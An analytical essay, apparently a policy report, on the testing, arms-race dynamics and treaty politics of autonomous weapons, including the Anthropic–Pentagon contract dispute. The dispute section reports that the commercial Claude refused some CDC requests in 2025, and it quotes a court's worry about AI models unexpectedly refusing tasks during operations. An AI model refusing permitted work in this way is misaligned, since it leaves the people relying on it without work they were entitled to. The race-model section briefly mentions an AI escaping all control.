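The main objection is that the manager would have to use this power against their own program. Halting a drone means telling the deputy secretary, in one of the monthly progress reports the memorandum requires, that a promised delivery will be late. A conscientious manager may do it anyway. But companies don't let even an honest head of sales audit the accounts, because small judgments tend to favor the interests of the person making them.

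Decisions about which failures count and when to restart a test can change the result completely. A drone that goes wrong on average once in 100 engagements has only about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the manager responds to each failure with a minor adjustment that fixes nothing and restarts the count, the drone has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. An accurate report of only the final series would then mislead its readers. Someone outside the program has to record every attempt and decide, before seeing the results, which failures count.

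Outsiders may find that hard to check. The manager is due to receive authority to classify information about these systems, presumably including test results. The manager will also lead the Pentagon's discussions of the systems with Congress, and the heads of other Pentagon organizations must coordinate with the manager before discussing the systems' test performance with Congress.

The senior review under Directive 3000.09 still applies and could serve as the outside check. However, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before fielding, and two of them, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for acquisition, also sit on the board that advises the manager. The third, the under secretary for policy, must now coordinate policy on uncrewed systems with the manager. Congress has another check, because the law requires an annual report on the approval and deployment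 of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

The arrangement would be much safer if the manager had to publish the maximum allowed failure rate, or at least give it to Congress, before testing began. The memorandum comes close to requiring this, since it gives the manager 120 days after appointment to produce a plan with "criteria and milestones for production gates". If those criteria limit how often a drone may attack the wrong target, the manager will find it harder to relax the standard as a deadline approaches. The critics' worries will prove justified if the criteria cover only prices and quantities.

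### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let the buyer decide when a product is ready. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and the January 2026 memorandum then required that wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

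Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

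The Pentagon's case was mostly about who decides. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, which no commander could accept in the middle of a battle. In public, Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

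The two sides therefore disagreed less about reliability than their language suggests. The Pentagon wanted lawfulness to be the only limit in the contract, and the law sets no reliability standard for AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the subject. Directive 3000.09 does require realistic tests, but the department can revise it. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would have left the Pentagon alone to judge reliability.

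There are good reasons to leave the decision to the Pentagon. It knows the mission and the alternatives. It also tests each new Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision, and a ban in a contract stays in force however well a future model does in those tests. But Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, and a buyer with a deadline has a motive to discount what Anthropic tells it. A company is also free not to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A contract could have met both sides' concerns by lifting the ban once a model had passed a test they had agreed on in advance.

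The immediate military stakes were small. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon.

On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth used two different laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged both designations, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them as illegal retaliation for the company's views. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

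On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. This can happen even if nobody at Anthropic can switch Claude off, because a model's training may lead it to refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Testers can look for unexpected refusals, as they would for any other failure, before a model is used in war.

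On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

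### Evidence from combat

Advocates of urgency have a strong answer to these demands for testing. Troops already fighting need evidence quickly too, and combat supplies more of it than any test range. At ten trials a day, a range would need nearly three years to match the number of Hornets Ukraine launched in about three months. The jamming in Ukraine is also real, and the Russians under attack are trying as hard as they can to make the drones fail.

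Soldiers at war also need to know only whether a new weapon is better than what they have, not whether it is safe in absolute terms. If a unit's piloted drones attack the wrong vehicle 2% of the time, a new drone that has completed 600 realistic trials without a failure is probably an improvement, since its failure rate is likely below 0.5%. Where jamming stops piloted drones altogether, the alternative may be an artillery barrage, which could kill more bystanders. If so, more testing would delay the safer weapon.

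But combat supplies this evidence only if somebody records what each drone hit. An attack drone destroys itself, and the argument for full autonomy is strongest where the radio link has failed, so nobody may see what it hit. Commanders might then hear about the tanks that drones destroyed but not the tractors they mistook for tanks. Mistakes in combat may also kill civilians, which mistakes against dummy targets on a test range do not.

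An army can gather much of the evidence while a person still decides on every attack. A drone whose operator selects each target can also carry software that silently records which target it would have chosen. Engineers can then compare the two choices and examine any disagreement closely, since the operator may be the one who was wrong. An army using drones as fast as Ukraine does could collect 2,995 such comparisons from real battlefields within weeks. The method can't show what the software would do after the last picture reaches the operator, so some live trials would still be necessary.

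The United States is not fighting a war like Ukraine's, so it can't rely on its own combat use for evidence, though it could ask for Ukraine's records. It could also put recording software in the small attack drones it is now giving its squads and fly the drones in exercises against opponents who jam, hide and deceive.

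## Whether a race makes weapons less safe and war more likely

More trials require more time or money, and a government that thinks a rival is about to overtake it may refuse both. Critics of the race argument therefore see urgency itself as a danger. They expect rivals to pressure each other into lowering safety standards, autonomous weapons to start fights that nobody ordered, and armies to field the weapons before diplomats can agree on rules.

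*Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, describing the first of these pressures. Work said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate the decision to kill to a machine. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to do so, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. By that reasoning, the United States and China could each give up a limit they believe in because of what they expect the other to do.

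### How a rival makes the leader less careful

The payoff tables for two states treated building as a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) also let each side choose how carefully to build. They modeled a race to create the first very powerful AI, but wrote that the model could apply to other technology races.

Each side has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a side down, so the side with the higher *c* − *s* wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability equal to its own *s*. If there is a disaster, both sides get 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a side minds losing. At *e* = 0 a side doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

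Suppose there are two sides, and both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when these are equal:

*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = *d*/*e*

The leader chooses complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. Otherwise it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, because if it were any more careful, the follower would cut its own precautions and win.

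| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Nobody has measured *d* or *e* for the United States and China, so the percentages are not forecasts. But even though the follower never wins in these cases, its presence creates all the risk, because a leader without a rival would choose complete safety.

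The last row gives some support to the case for urgency, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the lead has to come from capability, such as better engineers or more test ranges. A side that gets ahead by skipping tests takes the risk that a lead would have let it avoid. If both sides spend more and improve equally, *d* stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors usually increase the risk. If each side's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two sides and 83% with five. Surprisingly, they also found that the risk is lower when the sides know less. With two sides, the average risk falls to 50% if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, because neither can see that the race is close.

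That last result probably doesn't apply to weapons, because the ignorant sides in the model still judge the odds correctly, while the American officials who believed in the missile gap misjudged them. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.6 but thinks its lead is only 0.2. With enmity at 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk, twice what it needed to accept. Klare similarly warned that states hurrying to match a rival's *presumed* progress might field robotic weapons before anyone knew their limits.

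### What is different about weapons

The model treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, which makes sense for an AI that escapes all control. But a defective drone is more likely to kill its owner's troops or nearby civilians, and the rival may benefit. Suppose the leader's failure is worth 0.5 to the follower instead of 0. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the follower is indifferent when *s* − 0.2 = 0.5(1 − *s*). Because a follower who expects the leader's weapons to fail has less reason to rush, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to about 0.47, which reduces the risk from 80% to 53%.

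Weapons can also fail in part, and engineers can often repair them, which mattered in the calculation of whether to field drones early or wait. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk was 60%. If engineers catch half of all failures before they do serious harm, the risk would fall to 30% if safety levels stayed the same. But repair also makes cutting corners less dangerous, so a follower that was content to stay behind would now try to overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, where the follower can't overtake even with no precautions. The risk therefore falls only to 40%, and the race cancels a third of the benefit of repair.

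A third difference is that unsafe weapons are often less effective. The model treats safety purely as a delay, but a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks will be wasted on the wrong targets. An army that wants to win therefore has its own reason to fix many of the errors that endanger civilians. It has less reason to fix an error that doesn't make the weapon less effective, such as when a drone destroys the right truck without detecting the bus beside it.

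*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a later model, adds time to the race. Competitors advance in steps, and those who ignore safety move faster but risk setbacks. When someone could win soon, the competitors who ignored safety won, and society was worse off. In a long race the setbacks had time to matter, and under some conditions society even gained from more risk-taking. The danger therefore depends on whether someone can win soon. Officials who speak of 2027 as a deadline, or of dominance for decades, are describing a race that someone can. If rivals copy each other's drones within months, the competition is closer to the long race, and a state whose weapons keep failing will fall behind.

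Hegseth's cuts to the independent test office fit the simpler model fairly well, though a secretary who disliked bureaucracy might have made them even without a rival. But armies also have a selfish reason to keep humans involved because, as Sauer points out, autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops much faster than people can step in.

### Weapons that react to each other

Two autonomous weapons could be dangerous together even if each had been carefully tested. Sauer argues that nobody could train for, test or truly foresee what happens when two enemies' autonomous systems meet, because events would unfold too fast and neither side has the other's software. He thinks this could turn a crisis into a war. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, made a similar argument in *Army of None* (2018) and called the result a "flash war".

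Both compare it to automated trading, and Scharre discusses the stock-market crash of May 6, 2010. That afternoon an investment firm set a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock futures, regardless of price, at a pace that depended on how much others were trading. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which made the first program sell faster. According to a joint report by two American market regulators, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more. The Dow Jones index briefly fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later canceled thousands of trades.

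Something similar could happen at sea between two uncrewed boats. An American boat is programmed to follow Chinese vessels at 500 meters. A Chinese boat is programmed to fire warning shots at anything that stays within a kilometer. The American boat's software classifies the shots as an attack and fires back, and other boats on both sides join in. Each rule might look reasonable to the people who wrote it, and American testers cannot test their rule against Chinese software they have never seen.

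Scharre's main point is that war, unlike the stock market, has no exchange to pause both sides and no regulator to cancel trades. A state could install its own safeguard, for example by making each boat stop after one exchange of fire until a person renews its orders, but an enemy who learned of the rule could provoke the pause and then attack. Deception was a problem in the market too. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

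But the comparison exaggerates the speed of war, because drones take time to reach their targets. A Shahed flying at 185 kilometers per hour would take about 55 minutes to cross the 170 kilometers of the Taiwan Strait, long enough for two governments to speak. A fight could spread within seconds only among weapons that were already close together, and they would run out of ammunition. The more serious worry is that a commander might be unable to recall drones that had already left, because jamming that stops them from receiving a target also blocks an order to stop.

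Fast escalation is a plausible danger, but there is little direct evidence for it and nobody can yet quantify it. No publicly documented war has begun or grown because two sides' autonomous weapons reacted to each other. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that an automated system can act faster than its crew can respond, but only one side's software was involved and the fighting did not spread. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND Corporation war game in which the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation. That was a single game with imagined weapons, and the players knew they were not risking a real war.

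Klare described a slower danger that requires no malfunction. In 2016 the US Navy launched Sea Hunter, a 132-foot ship with no crew, to search the oceans for submarines for months at a time. If armed swarms of such ships closed in on a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, its captain might fear losing the missiles and launch them first. Russia or China might feel the same pressure if drones were hunting their mobile missile launchers. Remotely piloted swarms would pose the same danger, and better testing would increase it, because a captain would have more to fear from a swarm that finds submarines reliably. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping such swarms away from areas where nuclear-armed submarines patrol, but a navy hunting ordinary submarines may not know which kind it has found.

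### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

The main reply is that uncrewed weapons may make crises easier to end, because losing a drone leaves no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that they might kill about 150 people, which would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling them off would have been much harder if a crew had died. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with national-security professionals and found that they retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

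The reply is strongest for a single incident, but putting fewer lives at stake may also make incidents more frequent. Suppose crewed aircraft clash twice a year and each clash has a 1% chance of starting a war, for a total risk of about 2% a year. If drones cut the chance per clash to 0.25% but governments risk ten clashes a year instead of two, the total rises to about 2.5%.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, think autonomous weapons will probably make war more likely. They argue that the deaths of a country's own soldiers are the main political deterrent to starting a war, so a government that can send machines will fight more often. It would face less opposition at home to attacking a weak country, and it might start small clashes with a strong one, which could escalate. A weak country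 that can't kill the invader's soldiers might turn to terrorism instead. Better software would not help, because more capable weapons make it easier to leave soldiers out. They deliberately assume that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, so their argument would still apply if machines became as lawful as Arkin hopes.

Most of this argument applies to any weapon without a crew, including remotely piloted drones. Autonomy matters mainly because it would let a state replace far more soldiers. One of the paper's remedies is to require a significant human presence on the battlefield. This directly conflicts with Hammes's claim that a government owes its troops the best protection it can provide. Ukraine, which did not choose its war, has good reason to agree with Hammes. The argument against sparing soldiers is much stronger for a country that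 is deciding whether to attack.

### The treaty that was due in 2026

Diplomats have had a deadline too. In a 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and regulate all others. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier goal, but states missed that deadline as well as the one for a treaty.

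States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have used this rule to hold up the talks. But in September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the agreement a first step toward treaty talks.

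The next step was a review conference that began in Geneva on November 16. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations. By midweek 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that has lobbied longest for a ban.

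Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. The original proposal was to *negotiate* a binding *protocol*, the convention's term for an added treaty. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters reduced this to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but news agencies also reported that Russia had weakened the outcome.

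The parties now have until 2028 to work out the instrument, and have not decided whether it will be binding. The meeting's Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The diplomat's view seems fairer, because the talks now have an end date but any party can still stop them from producing rules.

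Support looks much stronger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On December 1, 2025, states there adopted a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a similar resolution got 163 votes in October 2026.

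Governments give up little by supporting these resolutions. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, but asked only for further work "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could vote for it and still oppose a ban. The change in the American position is more informative. When a committee of the Assembly approved an earlier resolution in 2023, the United Nations did not list the United States among the five states that voted against it or the eight that abstained. In 2025, the United States voted against even this mild resolution.

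### Does fielding first prevent rules or shape them?

Advocates of an early treaty argue that it will be much harder to get once armies have the weapons. Sauer predicted that if a leading state fielded them first, others would follow. Once an army has autonomous drones, it trains units to use them, companies profit from them and war plans depend on them, and all of these become reasons to reject a ban. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned blinding lasers before any army had widely adopted them. Sauer admits that autonomous weapons matter more to armies than those lasers did, so the precedent is encouraging but limited.

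An advocate of urgency can argue that building a weapon early helps a state negotiate limits on it. The state knows which rules are practical and has something to trade, and a treaty it did not join would achieve little. In 1983 the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe to match Soviet ones, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 favored early builders even more, because it allowed nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967.

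But states that influence the rules do not always make them strict. The 1968 treaty let the five early builders keep their bombs. In 1970 the United States deployed the first missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The 1972 arms agreement did not limit these warheads, and the Soviet Union soon had its own. Of these cases, only the missiles in Europe clearly support fielding a weapon in order to get rid of it. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, whereas a state could formally give up its autonomous drones and then restore their autonomy with a software update.

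Russia got its way in Geneva by using a veto that every party to the convention has, including those with no drones, so it did not need to field anything first. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as they did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could still be used to shame states and companies, though it would do little to reassure the United States about China. Members can also leave, as several European countries near Russia have done with the mine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine.

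The Pentagon also has earlier deadlines than the diplomats, who are due to finish in 2028. Its Autonomous Warfare Command and its program for more than 200,000 small drones both have targets in 2027. Most of those drones will have pilots, so meeting the targets would not by itself put large numbers of lethal autonomous robots into service before there are rules, but a software update to the same drones might.
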